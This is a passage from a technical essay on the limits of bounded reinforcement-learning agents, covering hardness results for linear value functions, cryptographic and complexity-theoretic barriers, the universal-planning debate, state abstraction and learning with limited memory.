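The two bounds don't always match, because log|M| appears only in the upper one. For the panel with unrelated settings, log|M| is about 1.5 billion, so the gap can be large. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) describes a later version of the coefficient that leaves a similar gap. According to *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025), the tradeoff between the difficulty of estimating a model and the difficulty of making decisions is still largely unsolved.

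A bounded agent may also be unable to include a complete model of its environment in its class of models. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the coefficient to models that give each outcome a set of possible probabilities instead of an exact one. An agent can then describe the parts of the environment it understands and leave the rest unspecified.

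## When approximation fails for want of data or computation

Even if a short formula gives the value of every action exactly, an agent may be unable to find it. In some environments the agent would need far too much data. In others it soon has enough data, but working out the formula would take far too long.

### Linear values that take exponential data to learn

In the linear MDPs of Jin and colleagues, both the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. A weaker assumption is that only the optimal values are. Write Q*(s, a) for the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The assumption is that some unknown weights θ_1, …, θ_d satisfy

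Q*(s, a) = θ_1 φ_1(s, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(s, a)

for every state-action pair. This is realizability for linear functions. An agent that knew the weights would know the best action everywhere. On the switch panel with linear rewards the assumption is enough for fast learning, because actions have no later effects and each try measures one value directly.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that it is not enough when actions do have later effects. Their agent knows the features and has a simulator, which it can ask about any action in any state. It only has to find a good action for one given state. In the worst case it still needs a number of queries of at least order

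min(e^(cd), 2^H)

where H is the number of steps in an episode and c is a positive constant. An agent without a simulator can do no better.

The construction relies on the fact that in d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be *nearly* perpendicular grows exponentially with d. Weisz and colleagues take a huge set of nearly perpendicular directions and give every state one action for each. The unknown weights point in the direction of one secret action. That action is worth more than the others, which are all worth nearly the same.

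The agent could try actions one at a time to find the secret one, but there are exponentially many. It could also try to infer the secret action from the rewards at the last step. Those rewards are random, and the secret action's advantage there is exponentially small in H, so the agent would need exponentially many samples to detect it. The advantage is multiplied with each step back towards the start, so an agent that misses the secret action at the first step loses a lot of reward.

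That small amount of randomness is the only randomness in this environment, and it makes learning much harder. Weisz and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showing that, in environments with no randomness, an agent that assumes linear optimal values can learn while acting suboptimally at most d times, however many episodes it plays.

### Why realizability is too weak

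In a problem with several steps, the agent never observes Q* directly. It sees a reward and a next state, and to estimate Q* it must add the reward to an estimate of that state's optimal value.

Suppose the agent works backwards from the last step, fitting the weights by least squares. Its estimates for the last step will be slightly wrong. Realizability guarantees that the values at the step before are a weighted sum of features only if they are computed from exact optimal values. Values computed from slightly wrong estimates may form a function that no choice of weights can represent. The agent then fits the closest weighted sum it can, and the error may grow at every step.

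Weisz and colleagues show that this method works if the agent makes about H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² queries, where H is the number of steps, d is the number of features and δ is the tolerated shortfall. With 124 features and a shortfall of 0.05, that is about 6 million queries for one step and 4 × 10^30 for ten, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Bellman completeness removes the problem. It assumes that if the agent's value estimate for the next step is any weighted sum of the features, the values computed from it for the current step are also a weighted sum of the features. The agent can therefore fit those values even when its estimate is wrong. Linear MDPs have this property because their transition probabilities are linear in the features. It is also enough to assume that the values of every policy, including bad ones, are linear in the features. The agent can then run its current policy to measure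 its values, improve the policy, and repeat.

Even then, small errors in the features limit how good a policy an agent can find efficiently. If a weighted sum of d features matches every policy's values to within ε, an agent can efficiently find a policy whose shortfall is of order √d × ε. Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that reducing the shortfall to order ε can take exponentially many queries. With 100 features, the shortfall an agent can efficiently guarantee is about ten times larger than the features' accuracy would seem to allow.

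### A clear best action

The environment of Weisz and colleagues depends on a minute difference between actions. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, found that when the best action in each state is clearly better than the second best, learning is easy only for an agent with a simulator.

Their counterexample is simple enough to check by hand. Take m nearly perpendicular directions v_1, …, v_m, each of length 1, such that the product v_i·v_j of any two lies between −1/6 and 1/6. There is one state and one action for each direction, plus an end state where the best the agent can do is earn nothing more. One action, number k, is secret. If the agent is in state i and takes some other action j, it moves to state j with probability

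p = v_i·v_j + 1/3

and otherwise goes to the end state. It also receives a reward of −p/3. The optimal value of state j turns out to be v_j·v_k + 1/3, so the action is worth

p × (v_j·v_k + 1/3) − p/3 = p × (v_j·v_k)

The reward exactly cancels the part of the formula that isn't a weighted sum of known features, leaving a sum whose weights are the secret direction v_k. But the reward doesn't depend on which action is secret, so an agent that tries an ordinary action learns only that this action isn't the secret one.

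The secret action earns at least 1/6 and then ends the useful part of the episode. Of the remaining actions, the one with the same number as the current state is worth exactly 1/8, and all the others are worth at most 1/12. The best action in every state is therefore worth at least 1/24 more than the next best, however long the episode.

At the last step, the rewards follow the linear formula and so reveal v_k. But p is at most 1/2, so the agent has at best an even chance of surviving each step. In an episode of 31 steps, it reaches the last one less than one time in a billion. Otherwise it must find the secret action by luck. The number of actions can be as large as e^(d/288), which is about 10^15 when d is 10,000. Wang and colleagues prove that getting within 0.05 of the optimum can take a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H.

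This environment is easy with a simulator, because the agent can query the last step directly and get all the weights from d + 1 well-chosen queries. More generally, a clear gap lets the agent identify the best action *exactly* from fairly accurate estimates, so no error passes back to the previous step. An agent that can't choose which state to start from may never get those estimates.

Wang and colleagues also give two extra assumptions under which an agent without a simulator can learn efficiently if there is a gap. One is that the loss from a policy doesn't vary too much between the states it reaches. The other, *hypercontractivity*, limits how much of the features' variation comes from rare, extreme values. Normal distributions satisfy it. Both assumptions prevent the problem in the counterexample, where nearly all the useful information is in states that the agent almost never reaches.

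### The eluder dimension of one artificial neuron

Neural networks can represent far more than weighted sums of fixed features, which makes worst-case guarantees harder to obtain. A common building block is the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, proved that a single such unit with d inputs has an eluder dimension of at least

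(R/4ε)^(d/2)

where R limits the size of the weights and ε is the tolerance. The inputs here form a vector of length at most 1. With 30 inputs, R = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 5^15, or about 30 billion. For a weighted sum of the same inputs, the eluder dimension is around 30 times a logarithm.

The proof uses the unit's flat region. Li and colleagues choose many well-separated inputs and, for each one, set the weights so that the output is nonzero there and zero at all the others. An agent that has observed only zeros therefore can't tell which of the inputs it hasn't tried gives a nonzero output.

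The same thing can happen on the switch panel. Suppose a ReLU unit counts the switches that match a secret setting and subtracts 29. It outputs 1 if all 30 match and zero otherwise. One unit can therefore represent any of the secret-setting rules, but an agent can learn such a rule only by trying settings one by one, so the large eluder dimension reflects a real difficulty in this case.

Approximation need not fail for a typical network. The eluder dimension covers every function that some choice of weights could produce, including needle-in-a-haystack functions that may never arise in practice. Li and colleagues note that guarantees based on it can be too loose.

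Functions that look complicated can also have a small eluder dimension. Suppose there are 30 switches, and the reward depends on whether an even number of the switches in some secret group are on. A formula that applies any increasing function to a weighted sum of features would need at least 32,767 features to represent all such rules. But the eluder dimension is at most 30, because each informative try gives one equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and 30 independent equations identify the group.

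### Short rules that no efficient learner can find

An agent can also have all the data it needs but too little computation to use them. The clearest examples come from cryptography. Anyone who has the secret key to a *pseudorandom function* can quickly compute its output for any input. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can do more than negligibly better than chance at distinguishing the function from one whose outputs are random, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs.

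Suppose such a function with a 128-bit key determines which of the four actions is rewarded in each setting of the switch panel. A short program plus the key describes the whole rule, so the universal prior gives it far more weight than a typical patternless list. The agent needs very little data to identify the key. If it sees after each round which action would have been rewarded, each new setting rules out about three-quarters of the remaining wrong keys. After 75 settings, the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in four million.

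There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and checking them all at a trillion a second would take around 10^19 years. There might be a faster way to find the right key if the function is badly designed, but by definition no efficient method works against a pseudorandom function.

The same definition rules out partial success. Suppose an efficient learner could predict the rewarded action in new settings noticeably more than a quarter of the time. We could then tell a pseudorandom rule from a truly random one by training the learner on some settings and counting its correct predictions on others. No learner can average better than a quarter on a truly random rule, so a higher score would show that the rule was pseudorandom. By definition, no efficient test can do this, so an efficient agent on this panel does about as badly as if the settings were unrelated.

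A preference for simplicity therefore helps a bounded agent only if the agent can detect the environment's simplicity with the computation it has. Lattimore and Hutter's learner, which picks the simplest rule that fits, would soon master the panel, but it is uncomputable, and no efficient learner can match it here.

The argument assumes that pseudorandom functions exist. Cryptographers know how to build them from any *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist either. Proving that they do would settle the P versus NP problem, which Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes as the question of whether many apparently hard problems have an undiscovered shortcut. If P equals NP, an efficient algorithm could find the key. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, which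 only implies that some problems are hard in the worst case, because pseudorandom functions need problems that are hard for almost every key. Most of modern cryptography depends on a similar assumption.

### Enough data, too much computation

Pseudorandom functions have no helpful features. Reinforcement learning can be computationally hard even when the agent is given features in which the optimal values are exactly linear.

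The hard cases of Weisz and Wang need a number of actions that grows with the number of features. If there are only a few actions, and the optimal values of both states and state-action pairs are linear, algorithms exist that need only a polynomial amount of data. In 2022, Daniel Kane, Sihan Liu, Shachar Lovett and Gaurav Mahajan proved that no algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial *time* unless NP = RP, which would mean that efficient randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The result holds with two actions and deterministic transitions, as long as the rewards are random. If the rewards are deterministic too, the problem takes only about dH steps of computation.

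Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, strengthened this. For environments with three actions, they ruled out running times up to about

exp(min(d, H)^(1/4))

ignoring logarithms. The best algorithms they describe take about exp(min(d, √H)), so the true cost lies somewhere between. They also proved a bound of about exp(√H), which nearly matches the algorithms, but it requires many more features than steps.

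In their proof, Kane and colleagues build a logic puzzle called *3-SAT* into the environment. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Each state includes one assignment of the variables, and the agent's actions change it. The agent receives a reward only at the end, with a probability that falls as it makes more changes and as its assignment gets further from a hidden solution. They choose the reward probabilities so that the optimal value is a low-degree polynomial in the variables. Products of variables can then serve as features, and the unknown weights encode the solution.

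The rewards are so rare that an agent running for less than exponential time will almost certainly see only zeros. Someone trying to solve the puzzle can therefore simulate the environment without knowing the solution, by giving the learning algorithm a reward of zero every time. If the algorithm still finds a good policy, that policy leads to a solution. A fast learning algorithm would thus give a fast method for solving 3-SAT.

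### The hypothesis behind the exponential bound

The 2022 result depends on NP ≠ RP, which has been neither proved nor refuted. The 2023 result depends on the randomised version of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, and that hypothesis is false.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the original hypothesis in 1999. It states that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some positive constant c. The randomised version extends this to algorithms that may toss coins. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that take

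2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so no constant c works. These algorithms don't toss coins, but a randomised algorithm is free not to, so they refute the randomised version as well.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call the two results "candidate refutations" in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. That description is now too cautious because, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof checker Lean has verified OpenAI's argument with a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the exponential time hypothesis. The algorithms' running times are far from polynomial, so they leave P versus NP open.

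The 2023 theorem therefore no longer establishes its exponential bound, but most of the bound can probably be recovered. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, a weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. One equivalent form is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n. Brunner and colleagues prove that many bounds derived from the old hypothesis also follow from the weaker one, with a slightly smaller exponent, and that the same is true for randomised algorithms.

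They don't discuss reinforcement learning, but the arithmetic is easy to apply to it. The power of 1/4 suggests that the 2023 proof turns a puzzle with n variables into an environment where d and H are about n⁴. If so, a learning algorithm that took exp(min(d, H)^(1/4 − ε)) steps would solve the puzzle in about exp(n^(1 − 4ε)) steps, which would contradict the randomised Satisfiability Hypothesis. The lower bound would then keep almost the same form, with the exponent 1/4 replaced by any smaller number.

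The new algorithms also make no difference at any realistic size. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, worked out the constants hidden in OpenAI's proof. For puzzles with a limited number of conditions per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only when the total number of variables and conditions is more than a billion digits long in binary. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that, for 3-SAT in general, algorithms of the kind it studies give no gain below about 2^6000 variables.

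Still, the episode is a reason to be less confident in hardness results of this kind. Hundreds of studies relied on the old hypothesis. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough. The Satisfiability Hypothesis could fail too. The 2022 result and the argument from pseudorandom functions are safer, since they fail only if some problems that seem to need more than polynomial time can be solved within it.

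### Is learning human-like behaviour intractable?

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved something much broader, that no practical method can produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. They imagine an engineer who can sample situations paired with human behaviours, and who wants a program that does at least somewhat better than chance at behaving suitably in new situations. They relate this task to a learning problem known to be NP-hard. From this they argue that even the engineer's modest aim is intractable if efficient randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP, which is essentially the same assumption the 2022 result relies on.

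Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that the claim is about the distribution of situations and behaviours that people actually produce, while the proof allows *any* distribution that an efficient program can sample from. The proof therefore shows at most that no efficient learner succeeds on all such distributions, and the distribution of human behaviour may not be one of the hard ones.

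The gap invalidates the claim. Nothing in the proof is specific to people, so the same reasoning would apply to any source of data. We could relabel the situations as settings of the switch panel and the behaviours as rewarded actions, and conclude that learning to operate the panel is intractable. That is true in the worst case, as the pseudorandom rule shows, but the agent can learn a rule like "Action 2 if switch 7 is on, otherwise action 1" in a few minutes.

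Guerzhoy also sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. First, it would need a precise definition of "human-like". If a person picks lottery numbers with a cipher and a secret key, no efficient learner can predict them, but a machine needn't predict them to behave like a human. Second, every real learner has an inductive bias. To show that a particular system can't learn human behaviour, we would have to show that its bias suits that behaviour badly, and a theorem about all possible distributions doesn't show that.

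The surviving claim is about learning in general. If NP ≠ RP, no efficient learner can do better than chance on every source of data with a short description that looks learnable. The pseudorandom panel already gives a concrete example, under a stronger assumption. Neither result makes it likely that machines *can* learn to behave like people, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that they can. Settling the question requires evidence about how people behave and what particular learners can learn easily.

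## What a bounded agent can leave out

An agent that can learn a good policy also needs enough memory to store it. In 1989 *AI Magazine* ran a debate about *universal plans*, which the computer scientist Marcel Schoppers had proposed. A universal plan fixes in advance what a robot should do for every combination of sensor readings. Schoppers's critics doubted that such a plan could fit in any machine.

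### More policies than circuits

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, made the case against them by counting. Suppose a robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and a motors that it can switch on in any combination. There are 2^n possible situations and 2^a possible responses to each, so the number of universal plans is

(2^a)^(2^n)

The robot has to store its plan in some physical form, such as a circuit of logic gates with two inputs and one output each. There are 16 types of gate, because a gate can give 0 or 1 for each of its four input combinations. To describe a circuit with g gates, we list the type of each gate and say which sensor or gate feeds each of the 2g gate inputs and each motor. The number of circuits is therefore at most

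16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

The number of circuits with g gates reaches the number of plans only when g is very large. Ginsberg concluded that a typical plan for an agent with n sensors needs on the order of 2^n gates. A more careful calculation gives 2^n/n, which still nearly doubles with each extra sensor.

The panel of 30 switches has 30 such sensors, and two output signals can specify any of four actions. By this count, circuits with 39 million gates can implement fewer than one in every 2^24,000,000 policies. A typical policy for a panel with 60 switches would need about 20 quadrillion gates. But the rule "Action 2 if switch 7 is on, otherwise action 1" needs only one gate.

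Ginsberg also considered a robot that settles for roughly the right action, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6. This doesn't help in general, because even a plan that only determines whether to act needs a number of gates of the same order.

Ginsberg's argument applies more widely than he wanted, because a computer that works out its next move as it goes along is also a collection of gates. Short programs can produce no more policies than there are short programs, however long they run. Ginsberg saw this problem but still expected computers to be able to plan, because people manage to work out what to do. He accepted that this hope depends on the world behaving predictably.

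### Useful policies are not typical

Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the same argument would make vision impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Seeing and acting both have structure that a small circuit can exploit, so neither requires an arbitrary function of its inputs.

One of Ginsberg's examples was a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be in more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and a universal plan needs a response to each. In a day, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks it sees. He ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements. Its decision circuit has 152 gates and acts correctly in every arrangement.

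Blockhead tracks the scene with a few movable markers. It puts one marker on the block it has to copy next and another on a block with the same letter. If other blocks are on top of the matching block, it moves them to the table one by one without looking at their letters. Then it adds the matching block to the copy and moves the first marker up a level. Most of the differences between the 10^56 arrangements never affect its next move.

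Blockhead needs more than its 152 gates. A separate visual system finds the blocks and moves the markers, and Chapman let it read the positions directly from the simulation. The markers also act as memory, so Blockhead can respond differently to the same scene at different times, which a universal plan cannot do. Most importantly, Chapman himself worked out what the program could ignore. He conceded that Pengi, an earlier system with the same design, didn't improve with practice and couldn't recognise some kinds of new situation.

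The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ginsberg did not object to planning for every reasonably likely situation, or even for the "vaguely likely ones". *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended storing responses for whole classes of situations, which uses more memory but saves time. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) then distinguished plans that specify an action in every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations. The count is correct for plans picked at random, but it does not show how many of the plans a robot would actually want are compact.

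### Merging similar states

Blockhead works because it treats many situations as one. The general technique, *state abstraction*, maps the original states to a smaller set of abstract states. The agent plans in a smaller MDP, where each abstract state's rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over the original states merged into it. The agent then takes the same action in all the original states that share an abstract state.

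Suppose only actions 1 and 2 on the switch panel earn anything. When switch 7 is on, action 2 earns 0.9 and action 1 earns 0.1. When switch 7 is off, action 1 earns 0.5, and action 2 earns 0.505 if switch 12 is on and 0.495 if it is off. An agent that looks only at switch 7 has two abstract states instead of about a billion. With switch 7 off, both actions seem to earn 0.5 on average. If the agent picks action 1, it loses 0.005 in the quarter of rounds when switch 7 is off and switch 12 is on. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected total loss is 0.0125, out of a best possible total of about 7.

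Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, give a guarantee for any finite MDP with rewards between 0 and 1. If the optimal values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action, then from any starting state the agent loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof has three parts. Averaging over merged states adds an error of up to ε at each time step, so the values in the smaller MDP differ from the true ones by at most ε/(1 − γ). The action that looks best may therefore be worse than the best one by up to twice that amount. The agent may make such a mistake at every time step, which multiplies the maximum loss by another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

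In the example, ε is 0.01, so the bound is 2, more than 100 times the actual loss. The bound is this loose because a mistake on the panel doesn't affect later settings. When actions do have lasting effects, the merged values must agree very closely for the bound to be useful. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, total reward can range from 0 to 100, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the merged values agree to within 0.005.

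An agent could instead merge states that have similar rewards and similar transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues' bound for this method grows with the number of original states, because tiny differences in the probability of each next state can add up. Merging by optimal value avoids this growth, but to tell which states have similar optimal values, the agent must already know roughly what those values are, and finding them was the original problem.

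### Few abstract states for any environment

In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014), Marcus Hutter merged histories, rather than states, by value, so the environment doesn't have to be an MDP and the agent never has to meet the same situation twice.

After any history, the optimal value of each action lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Divide this range into intervals of width w, and merge two histories if, for every action, their values fall in the same interval. Each action has about 1/(w(1 − γ)) intervals, so with A actions the number of abstract states is at most about that number to the power A. Hutter's bound on the lost reward is the same as the one above, with w in place of ε. To keep the shortfall within ε, we can therefore set w to ε(1 − γ)²/2. The number of abstract states is then at most

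(3 / (ε(1 − γ)³))^A

where the 3, instead of 2, allows for rounding up. The size of the environment doesn't appear, and the environment may even be infinite.

The number can still be large. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated shortfall of 0.5 out of a possible 10, it is 6,000^4, or about 1.3 × 10^15. The panel has far fewer settings than that, so the guarantee is useful only for much bigger environments. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of actions. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a thesis that Hutter supervised, Majeed reduces this growth by replacing each choice with a series of two-way choices. An agent with 1,024 actions makes ten two-way choices per step, which lowers the bound from a 3,869-digit number to about 33 trillion for the same discount factor and shortfall.

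Hutter's theorem proves that a suitable mapping exists, but finding or using it may take more computation or memory than an agent has. On the panel where the settings are unrelated and one action is rewarded in each, all settings with the same rewarded action have identical optimal values. Four abstract states are therefore enough for optimal play, however many switches the panel has. But to tell which abstract state it is in, the agent needs the whole list of rewarded actions, which takes 268 megabytes for 30 switches. If a pseudorandom function picks the rewarded action, the mapping has a short description, but no efficient agent can learn it.

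An agent with few abstract states may still need a large memory. A bounded agent has to compute its new internal state from the previous one and the latest observation. But the current abstract state and the next observation generally don't determine the next abstract state, so the agent may need the full history to work it out.

Majeed shows that, under suitable conditions, Q-learning still converges when merged histories have equal optimal values, even if the abstract process is not an MDP. If someone supplied a good mapping, the agent at the panel with unrelated settings would have 16 pairs to learn about instead of 4,294,967,296. Majeed argues that agents with suitable abstractions can act optimally in "a huge set of domains", but the thesis offers only foundations for future algorithms that could learn those abstractions.

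### How many bits a tolerated error saves

*Rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon developed for lossy compression, describes how much information we can leave out if we accept some error. Let X be an uncertain object, such as the environment, and Z a compressed version of it. A *distortion* function measures the harm from using Z in place of X. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits Z can carry about X while keeping the average distortion at most D.

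For the panel with unrelated settings, let X be the list of rewarded actions, and let the distortion be the share of settings for which the stored action is wrong. This share is also the agent's average loss per round. The standard formula for such a list gives

R(D) = 2 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) − D log₂ 3

bits per setting, for losses up to 0.75.

| Average loss per round | Bits per setting | Memory for the whole panel |
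|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 268 megabytes |
| 0.05 | 1.63 | 219 megabytes |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 106 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 28 megabytes |
| 0.75 (guessing) | 0 | none |

Accepting a mistake in one situation out of 20 saves only 18% of the memory. Ginsberg's conclusion therefore holds even for a robot that is allowed to get some situations completely wrong, as long as the situations have nothing in common.

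An agent can leave out more when some facts matter more than others. Arumugam and Van Roy, in *Deciding What to Model*, imagine an environment with many parts, where part n can add at most 1/n to the reward. They suggest that an agent can do well by learning a small fraction of the parts and ignoring the rest. This is too optimistic, because limits of 1/n shrink too slowly. If there are a million parts, an agent that learns only the first 1,000 could miss up to 6.9 of a possible 14.4 in reward. If each limit were half the one before, the first ten parts would account for all but a thousandth of the possible reward.

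### An agent that chooses what to learn

An agent that uses posterior sampling keeps exploring until it has identified every detail that could affect the best policy, however small the effect. Arumugam and Van Roy designed an agent that stops sooner. In each episode it does the following:

1. It works out which lossy version of the environment needs the fewest bits while keeping the distortion within D. In one variant, the distortion is the largest squared error in the optimal values.
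2. It draws a possible environment from its beliefs, and then a compressed version of that environment.
3. It follows the best policy for the compressed version and updates its beliefs with the results.

Over K episodes of H steps, the expected regret is at most

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D

where R(D) is calculated from the agent's initial beliefs, and Γ limits how much squared regret the agent incurs for each unit of information it gains. The first term is the cost of learning the simplified environment, and it grows only with the square root of K. The second is the permanent cost of having simplified. With ten steps per episode, the second term allows a loss of 22√D per episode, so keeping it below 0.5 requires a typical value error below about 0.023. The same bound applies to an agent that can acquire and retain only a fixed number of bits. That number takes the place of R(D), and D becomes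 the smallest distortion that the agent can achieve with it.

An agent can explore far less if it accepts an option close to the best. If a million slot machines have fixed payouts spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent may have to try nearly all of them to be sure of finding the best. An agent that accepts any payout within 0.05 of the maximum needs about 20 tries on average.

The theory has two gaps. Arumugam and Van Roy assume that Γ has a finite limit and leave the proof to future work. Their agent also keeps complete beliefs about the true environment and compresses them again in each episode, which an agent too small to store the environment couldn't do. The bound on bits limits how much the agent's target can depend on the environment's details, but not the memory and computation needed to choose that target.

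In *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Kumar and colleagues built a more practical version with neural networks. Their agent holds beliefs about the optimal values, so it needs no model of the environment. At each step it chooses an action that is good enough and depends on only a few bits of information from those beliefs. In one test the agent could swim up any of three rivers, and the river with the strongest current had the largest reward at its far end. A parameter sets the trade-off between how good the action is and how many bits it depends on. Depending on its value, the agent either settled for a smaller reward in an easier river or learned to reach the largest. With one value, it found the best policy sooner than a similar agent that always aims for the optimum.

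The experiments were small, and the parameter has to be tuned for each problem. Arumugam and colleagues leave open how to set it automatically. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would face the same difficulty, since it doesn't know beforehand how much reward it would give up by settling.

### What an agent with many goals has to keep

How much an agent can discard depends on the range of things it may have to do. If it has a single reward, it can ignore everything that doesn't affect that reward. At the opposite extreme, only the true model gives correct one-step value calculations for every policy and every possible value function, according to a result by Christopher Grimm and colleagues that Arumugam and Van Roy describe.

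Richens and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *General Agents Contain World Models* about agents that may never have been given a model or trained to build one. Their agent accepts goals that take many steps and achieves each with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. They show that an observer can approximate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

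The method is like offering someone a series of bets. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp with probability 0.3. We let the agent choose between two goals for 100 pulls: the lamp lights at most k times, or it lights more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A perfect agent picks the more likely goal, which is the second when k is 29 or less and the first when k is 30 or more. By varying k, we can see where its choice switches and infer that the probability is about 0.3. An agent whose chance of success falls up to 20% short of the best possible could choose wrongly only when k is 29 or 30, so its choices still reveal the probability to within about 0.01.

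Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete model of the environment. For a transition with probability p and goals of up to n steps, the guaranteed error is at most of order

√(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)))

so an agent that can handle longer goals must encode a more accurate model. The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and unchanging, that the agent sees its full state, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It doesn't apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals, whose choices may reveal almost nothing about the probabilities.

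The theorem allows the agent to store its model in compressed form, so a small agent can encode all the transition probabilities if a short formula gives them. If the transitions are unrelated, an accurate model can't be compressed much, and an agent without room for it will fail at some of the goals. The proof also relies on goals about every transition. An agent with no goals involving a lamp doesn't need to model a lever that only controls the lamp. A bounded agent can therefore leave out much of its environment if it has few goals, but in a complex enough environment it can't be competent at every goal.

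### Learning with too little memory

The results so far compare what an agent stores with what it needs. Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, instead asks how well an agent can learn when its memory is small throughout the learning process. The learner has to identify which of N possible truths holds. Like the bounded agents defined earlier, it has a fixed number of memory states, M, and a rule for moving between them. In each round it guesses the truth and then receives a noisy signal, but it never finds out whether the guess was right. A learner with unlimited memory would eventually be certain of the truth.

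Suppose two possibilities are equally likely, and each signal points to the true one two times out of three. A learner with two memory states can do no better than guess whatever the last signal indicated, which is right 67% of the time. Adding a third state as a halfway point between the two guesses raises this to nearly 80%. A contrary signal only occasionally moves the learner to the halfway point, and it needs another contrary signal to move to the other guess.

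A learner with three memory states can be right more often if it ignores one of three equally likely truths. Suppose the right signal arrives half the time and each wrong signal a quarter of the time. A learner that gives each truth its own memory state and follows the latest signal is right 50% of the time. If it instead ignores the third truth and uses all three memory states to tell the other two apart, it is right nearly 80% of the time when one of those two holds and never when the third does, which averages about 53%. Ignoring a truth is better than following the latest signal whenever the right signal is less than three times as likely as each wrong one. Leung proves more generally that the best truths to ignore are those that are improbable, unimportant or hard to distinguish from another.

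Raw observations are also worth discarding. If there are ten possible signals, a learner with 1,000 memory states can remember only the last three. Leung describes a better rule that records which hypothesis the evidence currently favours and how strongly. For any given problem, its error falls exponentially as the ratio of memory states to hypotheses rises.

Suppose the number of truths, N, grows in proportion to M^h, where M is the size of the memory. There is a sharp threshold at h = 1. If h is below 1, the learner's error tends to zero, provided that the signals continue to distinguish the truths well enough. If h is 1 or more, the learner ends up ignoring almost all the truths, and its success rate tends to the combined prior probability of the vanishingly small share it doesn't ignore. For example, if one truth has a prior probability of 1/2 and the others share the rest evenly, the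 learner can be right half the time. If all the truths are equally likely, its success rate tends to zero.

The threshold is easier to interpret in bits. A memory of b bits has 2^b states, so h is the number of bits needed to specify the truth divided by the number of bits of memory. In the limit, an agent can learn a truth that fills 90% of its memory but not one that would fill 110%. The cutoff is sharp because Leung's learner is rewarded only for identifying the exact truth. An agent rewarded for each action benefits from partial knowledge, so its performance declines gradually as its memory shrinks. This is why, in the rate-distortion table, an agent with 82% of the memory needed for the full list still chooses correctly in 95% of settings.

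### Agents that keep learning

A small agent can also use the same memory for different things at different times. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) credits Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton with the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that the world is bigger than the agent. On this view, an agent may lack the capacity for the best fixed policy, so it should keep adapting an approximate one to its current situation.

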